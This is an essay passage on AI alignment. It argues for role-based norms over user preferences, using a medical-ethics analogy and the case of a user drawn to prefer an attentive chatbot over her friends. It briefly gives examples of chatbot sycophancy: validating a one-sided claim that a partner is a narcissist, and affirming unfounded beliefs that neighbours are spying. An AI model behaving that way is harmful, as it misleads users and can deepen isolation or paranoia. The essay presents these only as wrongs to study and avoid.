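A harder case is a chatbot that never lies to Ruth but is always available and attentive, which makes it a little easier to talk to than her friends. After two years she might prefer its company to theirs. She would endorse the change, her preferences would fit together, and she might have no false beliefs about it. A limit on manipulation would settle this case only if we had already decided whether the chatbot's influence counts as manipulation.

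In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that an AI system should be aligned with norms suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. They think the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. Medicine already works somewhat like this. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have great power over what patients believe about their health and which treatments they can get, and that medical ethics limits how doctors may use that power. A doctor who lies to a patient has done wrong even if the patient is always grateful afterward.

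A developer could apply norms like these without predicting what anyone will think in two years. A chatbot shouldn't tell a user that their partner is a narcissist after hearing one side of an argument, or agree that the neighbours are spying on them when the only evidence is a flickering light. Reviewers can check the transcript for both mistakes the same day, and both would still be wrong if the user gave a thumbs-up or was grateful later.

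It is hard to get people to agree on the norms. Doctors have had centuries to work theirs out, but chatbots act as tutor, secretary and confidant to hundreds of millions of people at once, which no profession has ever had to do. People who have used chatbots for years may also disagree with people who never have about what a chatbot owes its users, partly because the chatbots have influenced their views. If Ruth had helped to write the rules at thirty-five, she might have wanted her chatbot to encourage her to ring her friends. At thirty-seven she might find that intrusive, and the developer would again have to choose between her earlier and later preferences.
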